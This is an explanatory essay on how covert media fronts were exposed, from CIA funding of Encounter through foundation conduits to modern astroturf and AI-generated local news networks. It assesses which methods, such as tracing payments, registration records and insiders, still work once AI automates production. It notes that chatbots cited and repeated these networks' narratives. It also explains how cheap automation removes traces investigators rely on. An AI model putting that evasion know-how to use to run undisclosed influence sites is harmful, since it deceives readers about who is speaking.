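# How covert media fronts were exposed, and which of those methods still work against AI-run publishing

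## What a covert media front is, and which parts of it AI replaces

A covert media front is a publication or organisation that presents itself as independent while a hidden party, the operator, funds or directs it. The operator may be a state, a company, a political group or a contractor. Governments ran many fronts during the Cold War, including magazines and news services, and local news websites secretly backed by a political client are a common form today. Operators often fund a front through a conduit, meaning a foundation, company or person whose name can appear in the accounts without raising questions. Staff, contributors and partners are witting if they know who the operator is and unwitting if they do not. The CIA was the operator of *Encounter*, a London monthly founded in 1953, and used foundations as conduits. Stephen Spender, one of the magazine's co-editors, was unwitting by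 his own account.

Writers on propaganda classify it by how it treats its source. White propaganda names the source, as Voice of America does when it identifies itself as the US government's broadcaster. Grey propaganda obscures the source, though the material is often accurate. The Kalamazoo Times of Michigan is a fair example. AFP found that the site carried weeks-old articles and press releases and was nearly identical to more than a dozen others in the state, all part of a group with links to conservative activists. Black propaganda gives a false source. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* cites an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, which found that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, created a network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets. In practice, grey and black propaganda overlap, since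 a title like "Kalamazoo Times" already implies a newsroom in Kalamazoo.

The Kalamazoo Times is also an astroturf outlet, a news site that poses as independent or local while serving a paying political or commercial client. The term comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and refers to fake grassroots support. Such outlets promote both Republicans and Democrats. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 locally branded sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed write-ups of local sports teams with political stories favouring Democratic candidates. Kalamazoo has since gained what looks like a second astroturf outlet, the Kalamazoo Beacon, which promotes a Democrat.

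### What a front is not

Slant is a poor test of whether an outlet is a covert front, because an openly partisan newspaper can be more slanted than any front while its readers know what they are getting. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of manipulation on social networks, treats covertness as separate from whether content is false or accounts are fake. It defines activity as covert if it lacks the disclosure that would let users put it in context. Open partisan advocacy and state broadcasters that name their owner usually meet this disclosure standard. The survey also makes an exception for anonymity, since people under a totalitarian regime may have to hide who they are. Hiding a name deceives nobody unless the writer pretends to be someone else. On that reasoning, an unsigned dissident newsletter is not a front as long as it has no concealed sponsor.

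Content farms are harder to distinguish from fronts because they publish cheap articles in bulk, often under invented bylines and with no visible owner. The difference is where the money comes from. A farm depends on advertising and closes when its traffic no longer brings in enough money, while a front is funded by its operator and can lose money for as long as the operator is willing to pay. AFP noticed that the Kalamazoo Times carried no advertisements and offered no subscriptions, which for a news site is a clue that someone else is covering the costs.

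The two kinds end up on the same lists. NewsGuard (2026) reported that it had identified 3,006 "AI Content Farms" and linked 358 of them, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose websites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Those 358 are fronts by the definitions used here, even though NewsGuard lists them as content farms.

### The working parts, and the trace each leaves

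Any front needs six things, and each leaves some trace, meaning anything that an outsider can observe.

| Part | What it consists of | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments from the operator, often through a conduit | Tax forms, campaign-finance filings, invoices |
| People | Managers, editors, reporters, contractors | Employment histories, memos, staff who talk |
| Production | Choosing topics, reporting, writing, editing | The articles: errors, bylines, pace, slant |
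| Hosting | Domains, servers, templates, advertising accounts | Registration records, certificates, shared tags |
| Distribution | Search engines, social platforms, chatbots, partner outlets | Platform logs, advertising records, citations |
| Audience | The people whom the operator wants to reach | Traffic measurements, complaints, readers' suspicions |

Even a clearly visible trace can be incomplete. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* used public records to show that a local news network had received at least $1.6 million in one election cycle from three political action committees, which raise and spend campaign money in the United States. The records established the payments, but it was difficult to match each one to a specific service, such as a run of favourable articles.

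Production is the only part of a front that leaves two kinds of traces. A clumsy translation or an invented reporter can show how an article was made. The choice of subjects can also show what the articles are for, even if they are well written. The Kalamazoo Beacon had published 16 stories when NPR reviewed it, and all 16 were about Sean McCann, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives.

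### Detection, attribution and exposure

Detection means noticing that an outlet is a front, attribution means establishing who operates it, and exposure means making that public with evidence. People tend to conflate the three, which require different evidence, are often done by different people, and can each succeed while another fails.

The Beacon's network is a recent example. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on the network for NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises the findings. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified 37 related websites. Registry and certificate data showed that all of them were set up on 15 September 2026 and that all but one were registered within eight minutes. This strongly suggests a single operator,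 but NPR could not find out who it was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement, and JoAnna Mendoza of Arizona, one of the candidates the sites promoted, said that she was not behind them and did not know who was. VisionHeight detected the network and NPR exposed it, but attribution was only partial, because the evidence linked the sites to each other and not to a known operator.

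Conversely, a platform or an intelligence service may know who runs a front and not tell anyone.

Attribution is difficult partly because investigators can rarely observe intent. Malkamäki and colleagues recommend accumulating evidence rather than relying on any single indicator, and investigators seem to have reached the same view through experience. Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who hunts AI-generated news sites, looks for a *faisceau d'indices*, a bundle of clues, none of which would be enough alone.

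A front can still be useful after it has been exposed. The *New York Times* had already run a front-page feature on Dougan's network when NewsGuard found leading chatbots repeating the network's narratives in a third of their responses. After OpenAI had replied to NPR about the 37 sites, NPR asked ChatGPT one of its questions five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time.

### How far the automation goes

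At the lowest degree of replacement, journalists use AI to draft, translate or paraphrase, but still decide what to publish. Much of the ordinary press now works this way. A front that does so keeps most of its staff, and they know as much about it as before.

A pipeline with human triggers automates more of the work. A person starts each article, and software does the rest. On The Wire by Acutus, for example, someone filled in a form to generate an article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*.

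Under full automation, software reports, writes, edits and publishes, while people only set the aim and supply money and accounts. At least one publication already runs this way openly. Le Fil IA is a French site that covers AI news from 46 feeds. Its article *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) carries a notice that agents wrote it, a second model checked the sources and nobody read it before publication. Unlike a front, the site discloses how it is produced, and there is no sign of a hidden sponsor.

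It is less clear whether any covert front is fully automated. A person started each article at The Wire by Acutus. VisionHeight only suspected that the operator of the 37 American sites used AI, based on the volume of articles posted in batches. NewsGuard's test found a substantial share of AI text on the 358 Storm-1516 sites, but a test of the text cannot show whether a person chose the topics or published the articles. None of these cases shows a fully automated front, but it would be surprising if none existed, because Manach has watched a single specialist in search-engine optimisation (SEO, getting pages ranked highly) publish thousands of articles a day, too many for anyone to read before they go out.

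If an operator automates everything possible, the front no longer needs people to produce its content. Most of the staff are gone, including the reporter who might have wondered about the budget and the editor who might have kept the memos. Somebody still wants the front to exist and pays for it. Software can set up the hosting, but the registrar still records the registration, and a human clerk would have been unlikely to register 36 domains in eight minutes.

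Outside companies still largely control distribution. Google accounts for more than 60% of the traffic of AI-generated news sites and Meta for 17%, according to *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), which GESTE, the French online publishers' association, released with the technology news site Next and the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie. Chatbots are a newer channel. When NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about candidates, once each, 19 of the responses cited the network. Gemini cited it in none. The operator's money is wasted unless the audience eventually consists of people.

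### How many AI-run sites there are

Two running counts give the scale. Both consist mainly of content farms, so neither is a count of fronts.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists a site only if it meets four conditions. There must be clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content, and strong evidence that the content is published without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in articles. The site must also look as though human journalists write it, and it must not clearly disclose its use of AI. NewsGuard listed 277 sites in June 2023, a figure Plagiarism Today also reports, and 966 by the time The Decoder published *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*. The total reached 3,006 on 12 March 2026 and 3,749 on 23 June, about thirteen times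 the number three years earlier.

NewsGuard's method has changed. In March 2026 it described a system in which detection software from Pangram Labs flags sites and analysts remove the false positives. That announcement listed only three conditions and left out the one about oversight. Some of the recent growth may therefore come from better detection or broader criteria. NewsGuard also put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month, but its totals for March and June imply about 220.

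Manach and Next compiled the French count. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, traces it from about 75 sites in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025. It had passed 4,000 by the time Press Gazette published *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, and Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, gave 8,900 that December. GESTE's release of July 2026 gives nearly 15,000. Le Fil IA relays a figure from Next of about 20,000 in November, but this is second-hand and, according to the site's own notice, no human editor read it. The definition has changed here too, since the December count covered sites "wholly or partly" generated by AI and the July count covered sites mostly generated by AI.

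Manach checks sites manually for his count. He told Jordaan that he has never used automatic detectors because they produce too many false positives and false negatives. He checks whether the journalist in the byline exists and how many articles that person signs in a day. He looks up the publisher in the site's legal notice, then checks which other domains share the site's registered owner or advertising ID. He also considers formulaic layout, but he looks more at metadata than at content.

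This lets him identify who is behind the sites as well as count them. Fewer than 300 publishers, mostly individuals or tiny companies, launched more than 75% of the sites. Most of the sites exist to earn advertising money. About 100 of these publishers manage link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to climb the search rankings, with more than 20 sites each and in some cases more than 10,000. The number of sites is therefore a weak guide to the number of people involved. Some of the owners are well known. The nine sites that Google dropped from Discover, its feed of recommended articles, in early November 2026 included three from the magazine group Reworld Media, and others ran under the names of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes.

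Médiamétrie measured their combined readership at 23 million monthly visitors in April 2026, up from 15.7 million the previous October. Part of the increase may be due to the sample, which grew from 186 visited sites to 232 over that period.

NewsGuard's current system starts with the text and how likely it is that a machine wrote it. Manach mostly starts with the records around the text and works towards an owner. He finds AI-generated text and images harder to recognise than he used to, but an advertising ID shared by 40 sites is just as easy to spot however well the articles are written. Methods of exposing a front should therefore be judged by whether the traces they rely on come from human production, which AI replaces, or from ownership, purpose, payment or distribution, which an operator still has to supply. Traces of ownership can survive automation and still not reveal the owner's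 name, as with the registration records of the 37 American sites.

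## Following the money

Payments can reveal more than registration records, because every payment has a payer and a payee, and either may have to report it by law. Reporters exposed *Encounter* largely by following payments, and the most detailed account of how they did it comes from its operator, the CIA. In *Hearts and Minds*, Warner (1999), a member of the agency's history staff, studied three organisations that the CIA had secretly funded. The CIA has since declassified the study with parts blacked out.

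One of the three was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals that the CIA created in 1950 and ran from Paris. It held conferences and published magazines, the best known of which was *Encounter*.

### A donor the editors could name

In the early years, a CIA officer would sometimes hand money to a client organisation and say it came from an anonymous donor. The CIA's *Trial and Error*, Warner's chapter on funding, explains that this did not last because the sums grew too large to have plausibly come from one person, and most clients needed a source of income they could name. The agency therefore created dummy charitable foundations and also passed money through real ones.

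The Farfield Foundation was convincing as the Congress's public patron. Irving Kristol, *Encounter*'s American co-editor for most of the 1950s, explained why in a 1967 letter that the CIA history quotes. Farfield's head, Julius Fleischmann, was a visible rich man, "yacht and all". Kristol had met the trustees at a cocktail party and could tell that they were rich too. The foundation also supported a Shakespeare festival in Connecticut. *Encounter* lost about $40,000 a year, which Kristol thought was a modest amount for even a small foundation to cover.

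British intelligence paid a smaller share, some of it in brown envelopes, according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (1999). An outsider can find little trace of cash payments, but can find the tax returns that a foundation has to file to look real.

### Patman and the misfiled forms

In late 1957 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began requiring tax-exempt organisations to file a detailed form called the 990-A. In one part, for the IRS's own use, a foundation listed each gift it had received and who gave it. In the other, which anyone could ask to see, it listed the grants it had made. The instructions were confusing, and accountants often attached both lists to the public part. IRS clerks often missed the mistake and put everything in the public file, where a reader could see both the foundation's donors and its beneficiaries.

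CIA officials were warned repeatedly that the arrangement could be exposed. The CIA history records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the risk early in 1961, and that another official feared a "cultural U-2 incident", a reference to the American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down the year before. IRS officials who knew of the arrangement cautioned that computerised tax records made exposure only a matter of time. The CIA's general counsel pressed for changes in 1962, but the office that managed the conduits thought he was exaggerating.

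Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was meanwhile investigating how tax-exempt foundations handled their money. In 1964 he became interested in the J.M. Kaplan Fund, a real foundation built on a grape-juice fortune, and the IRS told him in confidence that the fund had passed money for the CIA. On 10 August he asked the CIA for a briefing. The agency answered all but one of his questions and promised more information, but never provided it. On 31 August Patman announced in open session that the Kaplan Fund had been a CIA conduit and named eight other organizations that had paid into it during the relevant years, which the agency came to call the Patman Eight.

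The CIA stopped using the eight foundations, and the IRS restricted access to their files and to Kaplan's. But the eight had also given money to other real foundations, some of which had misfiled their own forms, and readers could still find the names of the eight in the donor lists on those forms. CIA officers did not realize how common this mistake was until December 1964, and a year later they were still finding returns that suggested someone was using the foundations as conduits.

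### The matching grants

*Ramparts*, then an obscure political magazine, worked out the links in 1966 and published them in early 1967. A former employee of the National Student Association, the main American federation of student governments, had told the magazine that the CIA funded the association. Its reporters needed to check the story, but nobody at the foundations would talk to them.

They already knew that four of the Patman Eight had given money to two Boston foundations, Independence and J. Frederick Brown, which shared an address. Both foundations had made grants to the student association and to the American Friends of the Middle East, which *The Nation* had linked to the CIA that May.

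The reporters then learned about the Sidney and Esther Rabb Charitable Foundation. In 1964 Rabb gave the student association $6,000 to pay off a debt. That year Rabb received $6,000 from the Price Fund, one of the eight bodies that Patman had named. Rabb had also received $15,000 from the Independence Foundation and shortly afterwards gave $15,000 to Farfield.

A foundation that chooses its own causes has no particular reason to give away exactly what it has just received. If the sums match, the donor probably picked the recipient and the foundation just passed the money on. One match could be a coincidence, since $6,000 is a round figure, but a second match through the same foundation, again involving a suspect payer, is much less likely to be chance. The $15,000 also led to the Congress. Bodies that Patman had named paid Independence, Independence paid Rabb, Rabb paid Farfield, and Farfield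 supported the Congress, which covered *Encounter*'s losses.

Warner says only that *Ramparts* "somehow learned" of the payments to and from Rabb. The misfiled forms are a plausible source, but the magazine may also have used the Price Fund's list of grants, which would have shown the $6,000 to Rabb at least until the IRS restricted the file.

The tax forms made it possible to detect that obscure funds were moving money through respectable foundations, but they could not have established that the CIA was the operator. That attribution depended on Patman, who had learned of the CIA's role from the IRS, and then on the student association, whose president confirmed the relationship to the *New York Times* in February 1967.

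### Why every grant led to every other

The CIA's grants stood out because they were large and because the agency made so many of them in a small field. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 made from 1963 to 1966 by 164 foundations, excluding the three biggest, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. The CIA had wholly or partly funded at least 108 of the 700, about 15%, and nearly half of those for international activities.

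The conduits were also connected. Each served several clients and took money from several payers, so its records contained names that led to further records. A researcher could start with the Price Fund, one of the eight names Patman had read out, and reach all three organisations in Warner's study. The Price Fund led to Rabb, Rabb's payments led to the student association, Farfield and Independence, and Independence led to the American Friends of the Middle East.

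Someone at the CIA worked this out before *Ramparts* published. In mid-1966 a team under Paul Henze, an officer on the agency's covert action staff, reviewed the damage. When Henze briefed Richard Helms, the director, Helms asked, "My God, it's really this bad, you say?" On 10 October Henze received a further report. Its author, whose name the CIA history withholds, warned that the public record held far more compromising material than people at the agency realised, and that it was easier to get at than they had assumed. Most of the history of the agency's funding through foundations might soon become public, and the agency could do little to soften the blow. The author thought the CIA might have two or three more years with luck, but that the shoe "could drop next week, or next month", because "every grant led to every other".

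The agency nevertheless did not expect a general collapse. It did not warn Congress or the president's intelligence advisory board.

The collapse came four months later. Once the student association had confirmed its part, dozens of reporters followed the same records further and exposed dozens of other organisations within a week, according to the CIA history. Journalists went through hundreds of tax records and grant lists and eventually identified more than 225 institutions as direct or indirect recipients, according to an essay published two years later in the *Virginia Quarterly Review*. *Ramparts* had mentioned the Congress only in passing, but newspapers investigated the foundations named in its article and confirmed the link between Farfield and the CIA.

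Much of this was already in print. In April 1966 the *New York Times* had linked the Congress and *Encounter* to CIA funding, but the articles drew little public reaction in the United States. The VQR essay attributes the stronger reaction the second time to a change in American attitudes towards official candour and the Cold War. Warner puts more weight on the admission, which gave reporters hard evidence to connect their leads. Both probably mattered, but the admission better explains why so many other organisations were exposed within days.

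The public also learned who had funded *Encounter* only after the CIA had stopped paying. The Congress for Cultural Freedom had given up the magazine in 1964, and the CIA had cut its ties to the Congress in September 1966, when the Ford Foundation took over the funding.

Warner concludes that the CIA's clients needed funding that was both plausible and secret, and that the two requirements contradicted each other. A donor has to be on record somewhere to satisfy anyone who asks, and the reporters read those records.

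### What the editors and contributors said

*Freedom of Encounter Magazine* (1966), a letter in The New York Times carrying the names of Kristol and his successor as editor, Melvin Lasky, answered the paper's articles of that year. It maintained that *Encounter* lived mainly on circulation and advertising, and that the Congress had met its small annual deficit until two years earlier. This may well have been an accurate account of who paid the magazine directly.

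A year later Stephen Spender, the British co-editor, wrote to the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge that someone in his position looks like either a "knave" or a "fool" once the deception is out. The letter is quoted by McLaren, who tells the story from Spender's side. Spender resigned. In 1994 he said he had long heard the rumours, and compared himself to a man who hears that his wife is unfaithful, asks her, and accepts her denial.

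Others admitted more openly that they had not wanted to know. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited another of the Congress's journals, recalled in a memoir that he had not known, "nor did I try very hard to find out". The CIA history quotes this alongside a passage from Norman Podhoretz, who had hoped to succeed Kristol at *Encounter* in 1958. Podhoretz had heard the rumours and thought them a romantic fantasy. He was unsure whether he would have refused the job if he had known: "Out of prudence, perhaps, but then perhaps not." Kristol had also found CIA funding implausible, because he believed that the agency concentrated on espionage and could not imagine John Foster Dulles, the conservative secretary of state, paying for a group of social democrats.

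The philosopher Richard Wollheim once asked to see the magazine's books. He had been invited to join its board, and he raised the rumours over dinner with Lasky and Spender. Lasky told Wollheim he could inspect the accounts, and Spender looked relieved. Then Lasky added that of course they would not open the books to everyone who fell for a crazy rumour. Wollheim turned down the invitation. McLaren writes that Lasky later admitted he had known about the CIA's money since well before 1963.

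Michael Josselson, the CIA officer who ran the Congress, argued that writers who did not know where the money came from could hardly be influenced by it. This is true of direct pressure. McLaren found only one clear case of the CIA vetoing an article, and Spender had already rejected that one. But the CIA did not need to instruct writers whose opinions it already liked, because it had helped choose the editors who selected them.

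### Client payments to Metric Media

American nonprofits still file a version of the same form, now called the 990. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism combined these returns with campaign-finance records to study Metric Media, a network of about 1,200 local-looking news sites that serve conservative clients. They had earlier used campaign records alone and found the $1.6 million mentioned above. Their 2024 CJR article, *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media*, traces over $14 million for 2021 and 2022, in about 25 transactions, from four nonprofits and four political action committees (PACs) to seven companies linked to the network.

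| Payer | Kind | Amount, 2021–22 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric Media Foundation | Nonprofit | About $4.8m | Publishing and distributing |
| Restoration of America | Nonprofit | $4.6m | Research and consulting |
| Restoration PAC | PAC | $1.78m | Production, media and management consulting |
| Franklin News Foundation; Institute for Citizen-Focused Service | Nonprofits | $1.3m together | Marketing and public relations |
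| People Who Play by the Rules PAC | PAC | $1.18m | Website, text messages, consulting |
| Saving Arizona PAC | PAC | About $0.24m | Mostly printing and postage |
| Defend Texas Liberty PAC | PAC | $0.06m | Not specified |

The method resembles what *Ramparts* did in 1966 with a shared address in Boston. The largest outside payment went to Salvo Page, a Delaware company whose name readers of the sites would not have recognized. Brian Timpone, a founder of Metric Media, signed its certificate of formation. The address on the tax filings matched that of two other companies in the network and the return address on a newspaper the network had mailed to voters in Ohio.

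The total includes $4.8 million from the Metric Media Foundation, which is itself part of the network, so roughly $9 million came from outside. The filings do not show who funded the foundation. The Tow Center had traced early grants from DonorsTrust, a fund through which conservative donors give anonymously, but found none after 2020. In the 1960s, careless accountants made lists of donors public, but outsiders can no longer get such a list from a correctly filed return.

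PACs report their spending in near real time, while a nonprofit's return becomes public one to two years later. Based on the amounts in the table, about three-quarters of the money appears only in the nonprofit returns. Voters could have known about the PACs' payments before the 2022 election, but the full $14 million did not become public until August 2024.

The stated purposes are still too vague to link a payment to an article, because Metric Media's companies also sell robocalls, text messages and websites. The researchers found hundreds of stories on election fraud that cited a handful of conservative think tanks, but no public record of those think tanks paying the network. The think tanks may have paid through someone else, or the network may have promoted them for free, and the lack of a record doesn't show which.

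When Metric Media expanded its network in 2020, it filled the sites with press releases and with stories that software generated from public data. Although production was already largely automatic, investigators could still find the clients' payments.

### Advertising income

The money a site receives from advertisers can also be evidence of its motive. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) documented a network of 340 Facebook pages, largely run from Vietnam, that sent readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe to websites full of AI-made stories. The pages published 355,296 posts from the start of 2025, including 3,919 on one day in May 2026, and drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares. Of the 5,894 posts the researchers checked from the pages devoted to Canadian news, 54% were false or unsupported.

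The income came through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges, which place advertisements on sites the advertiser has usually never heard of. So Canadian companies and public bodies were paying for invented stories about Canadian politics. They were not operators, because they had not chosen the site and did not know what it published.

The network's advertising pointed to a business, though the researchers might have suspected a political campaign if they had judged by content alone. The stories also pointed to a business, since the network used one template for politicians of opposing parties and changed only the names. By this report's definitions, it was a set of content farms. AFP reporters came to a similar view of Vietnamese-run pages that exploited quarrels on the Australian right. In The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*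 (2026), they described the pages as promoting websites designed for profit.

Advertising income does not rule out a political client. In *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined Romanian Facebook pages that promoted fringe news sites. One site's domain was hosted at the same internet address as the advertising servers of a company called AdNow, and DFRLab took this as confirmation that AdNow supplied the network's advertising income. It also cited reports tying AdNow to Russian influence campaigns and a Romanian news outlet's finding that many of the accounts suddenly turned into pages of political propaganda. An owner who has built an audience for advertisers can also rent it to a politician while still running the ads.

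### What a front costs

The larger the share of a front's budget that went on production, the more of the money trail automation removes. Budget figures are fairly good for Cold War fronts but poor for automated sites, and nobody appears to have published what one costs to run.

| Operation | Documented money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| *Encounter*, at its start in 1953 | $30,000 | Starting budget from the Congress |
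| *Encounter*, each year | About $40,000 | The deficit after sales and advertising, by Kristol's estimate |
| CIA's International Organizations Division, fiscal year 1953 | Over $28m | All its projects, including over $2.3m for cultural, labour and voluntary ones |
| Restoration News, 2024 | $2m | A site with human writers |
| Metric Media, 2021–22 | About $9m from outside over two years | About 1,200 heavily templated sites and other campaign services |

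The $30,000 comes from McLaren, the division's budget from Warner, and the figure for Restoration News from tax records in CJR's *Inside Restoration News, a Political Nonprofit's 'Newsroom'* (2026). Restoration of America funds Restoration News openly, so it is not a front, but it is a useful measure of what human writers cost. At its busiest, before the 2024 election, it published almost 20 articles a week. If it had kept that pace all year, each article would have cost about $1,900. The actual cost per article was presumably higher, though some of the money may have gone to podcasts.

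Known clients paid Metric Media $9 million over two years, which comes to less than $4,000 a year for each of its 1,200 sites. That isn't the same as what the sites cost to run, since it includes postage and text messages and leaves out any client who did not have to file. Still, it is the closest available figure to a price for a heavily automated local news site. *Encounter*'s deficit was roughly half a million dollars a year in today's money, more than a hundred times as much. The products are hardly comparable, since *Encounter* published leading writers and a templated site publishes very little of value. But an operator who only wants something that looks like a local paper no longer needs a budget on *Encounter*'s scale.

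Articles seem to cost even less to produce when a language model writes them, judging by content farms. These farms depend on advertising revenue, so each article must cost less than the small amount earned from the advertisements beside it.

### What is left when production is cheap

In its own review, the CIA blamed the weakness of its cover on the "sheer bulk" of the money, and the Church committee's figures show how much of its field the agency had come to occupy. An AI-run publisher's bill for software and hosting would be too small to stand out in anybody's accounts.

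Low costs also remove the reason for having a conduit. *Encounter* needed Farfield because editors, contributors and prospective board members wanted a plausible account of who was paying. An automated site has no staff to reassure, and readers know that a website can cost almost nothing, so few of them will wonder who funds it. Without a conduit, investigators have no conduit's tax return to examine, and the contradiction that Warner identified between plausibility and secrecy largely disappears. Better record-keeping cannot make up for this loss.

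Payments from clients, by contrast, depend on what the client hopes to gain, so a contractor will still send an invoice even if its articles cost nothing to produce. PACs paid Metric Media millions for influence over elections, although software was already producing many of its stories.

Reach can be expensive too. Most of the money the Saving Arizona PAC paid was for printing and postage, and AI does not make postage cheaper. In 2024 the network also ran more than 150 Facebook advertisements that linked to Restoration of America's website. If anything, a flood of free articles makes attention harder to win, and so more worth buying. But some operators get attention without paying for it. The 340 Facebook pages had a median of 11,000 followers, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon although nobody is known to have paid for that.

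Whether an outsider can see a payment depends mostly on who made it. In the United States, a PAC must quickly report what it spends and whom it pays. A nonprofit's payments to contractors can appear in its annual return, a year or two later. After the *Ramparts* affair, Ryan (1967) proposed in *Control of the CIA* that tax-exempt organisations should publish all their sources of income, but nonprofits still do not have to name individual donors. A private company, rich individual or foreign intelligence service that pays a publisher directly generally files nothing that the public can read. Advertising exchanges know which accounts they pay, but they release that information only by choice or when a court demands it.

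Following the money is therefore most likely to still work against a fully automated front when a domestic political group pays for it. The 37 sites that promoted Democratic candidates may be an example. If a PAC paid for them, its reports should list a payment, but the payee could be an obscure company and the stated purpose could be "consulting". A researcher would then have to connect the company to the sites by an address or a signature, as the Tow Center did with Salvo Page. If one wealthy supporter paid personally, there may be no filing.

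## Insiders, defectors and leaked documents

An operator who pays privately and files nothing still has to tell someone what to do. That person may talk, and someone may copy whatever the operator writes down. In the *Encounter* case, connecting the foundations to the CIA required people who already knew of the link.

Most evidence gathered from outside an operation shows only that two things are connected, such as two sites on one server or two foundations at one address. An insider or an internal document can show who gave the orders and why, which investigators otherwise have to infer. Insiders and internal documents have therefore produced the most conclusive attributions, though often late.

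### Agents and defectors

Pierre-Charles Pathé, a French writer, was a paid Soviet agent from 1961 until his arrest in 1979. In 1976 he started a newsletter, *Synthesis*, with KGB money. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *DISINFORMATION. Truth is the best defense*, he sent it to 70% of the deputies in the French parliament, 47% of the senators and several dozen journalists and ambassadors.

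The newsletter *Synthesis* attacked the United States as a "police democracy", and Pathé openly admired the Soviet Union. But many French writers held similar views without anyone paying them, so the articles could not show that the KGB was behind the newsletter. French counter-intelligence caught Pathé by watching the people he met. Time's *Crackdown on Disinformation* describes a long trail of contacts with Soviet diplomats. Officers were following one of the diplomats, who worked for the KGB, and arrested Pathé after a meeting. He went to prison on a five-year sentence.

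*Synthesis* had about as few insiders as a front can have. Pathé wrote it himself, knew who was paying and had no reason to tell anyone. He was vulnerable because he had to meet his handlers in person, in a city where French officers were already following them. An operator who uses software to write the newsletter does not need those meetings.

A defector exposed the KGB's press work in Japan. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major, worked in Tokyo under cover as a correspondent for the Soviet weekly *New Times*. He defected to the United States in October 1979 and testified to the House intelligence committee in 1982. He described how the KGB recruited Japanese journalists and used them to plant stories. One was a supposed last testament of the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, a KGB forgery that the daily *Sankei Shimbun* published in 1976. *Sankei* was a conservative, anti-communist paper, so anyone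 looking for pro-Soviet slant was unlikely to start there.

A defector usually knows one office well and can rarely prove what he says about it. Levchenko's account looks stronger now because Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who reached Britain in 1992 with notes he had copied from the files, had also recorded agents at large Japanese newspapers, including *Sankei*.

Such files can take half a century to surface. In 2022 journalists revealed that Jean Clémentin, a leading writer at the satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné*, had worked for Czechoslovak intelligence from 1957 to 1969. In 2024 they revealed that Philippe Grumbach, a former editor-in-chief of *L'Express* who had been dead for twenty years, had been a Soviet spy. Neither publication was a front, but exposure this late would have been just as useless to a front's readers.

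### What CIA officers told the New York Times

The fullest press account of the CIA's media holdings also came largely from insiders. *Worldwide Propaganda Network Built by the C.I.A.* (Crewdson, 1977), part of a *New York Times* series that December, reported that the network had included more than 800 news and public information organisations and individuals at its peak a decade earlier. A team spent three months on the inquiry, and many of its sources were unnamed current or former CIA officers.

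Crewdson gives no source for the figure of 800. A CIA official said some of the 800 were as important as Radio Free Europe, while others were more like "a third-string guy in Quito" with access to his local newspaper. The figure therefore includes individual journalists as well as whole broadcasters, and is not a count of fronts.

A few witnesses spoke on the record. John Kenneth Galbraith, who became ambassador to India in 1961, recalled an Indian journal called *Quest* that he thought dreadful. He discovered that the CIA was paying for it and had the agency close it down. More often, unnamed officers gave one account, and the organisation's own people gave a different one or did not comment.

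| Organisation | What CIA officials or former officers said | What its own people said |
|---|---|---|
| Research Council, a polling firm in Princeton | It was an asset because the CIA paid it so much | A co-founder confirmed that he had "just sort of run" it for the CIA |
| Editors Press Service, which supplied Latin American papers | It carried propaganda that the CIA had inspired | The owner recalled one connection, CIA money for a writer's travel |
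| *Vision*, a news magazine | The CIA once subsidised it | Founders and managers had seen no sign of CIA money |
| Forum World Features, a London news service | Its ostensible owner, John Hay Whitney, was witting | Whitney was too ill to answer |
| *Paris Match* | The CIA subsidised it in the early postwar years | Reporters could not reach anyone from that period |

These disagreements need not mean that anyone lied. The money for *Argumenten*, a Swedish publication, went through a channel so complicated that its editor did not know where it came from, so an editor's sincere denial is weak evidence. Anonymous officers' claims are also hard to rely on when nobody can check them, and some officers may have enjoyed exaggerating the network. One claimed that the agency "had" at least one newspaper in every foreign capital.

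The officers were most useful for explaining the reasoning behind the fronts. A former senior official said the CIA preferred English-language papers because American ownership of them looked natural. Radio Swan, a CIA station in the Caribbean, nominally belonged to a steamship company that had not owned a steamship for some time. The station turned away advertisers for months, then had to accept some to look like a business. An outsider could have noticed the refusals, much as AFP noticed the lack of advertisements on the Kalamazoo Times.

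In 1975 a leaked memo exposed the CIA's ties to the news service Forum World Features, but only an insider could have described how it treated its American clients. At one time these included 30 newspapers, among them the *Washington Post*. Selling to them made the cover more convincing, but the CIA insisted that it did not place propaganda in the American press. An official recalled that staff took trouble to send these clients only legitimate news, so a reader in Washington could have studied the service's articles for years and found nothing wrong.

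### An employee at Journatic

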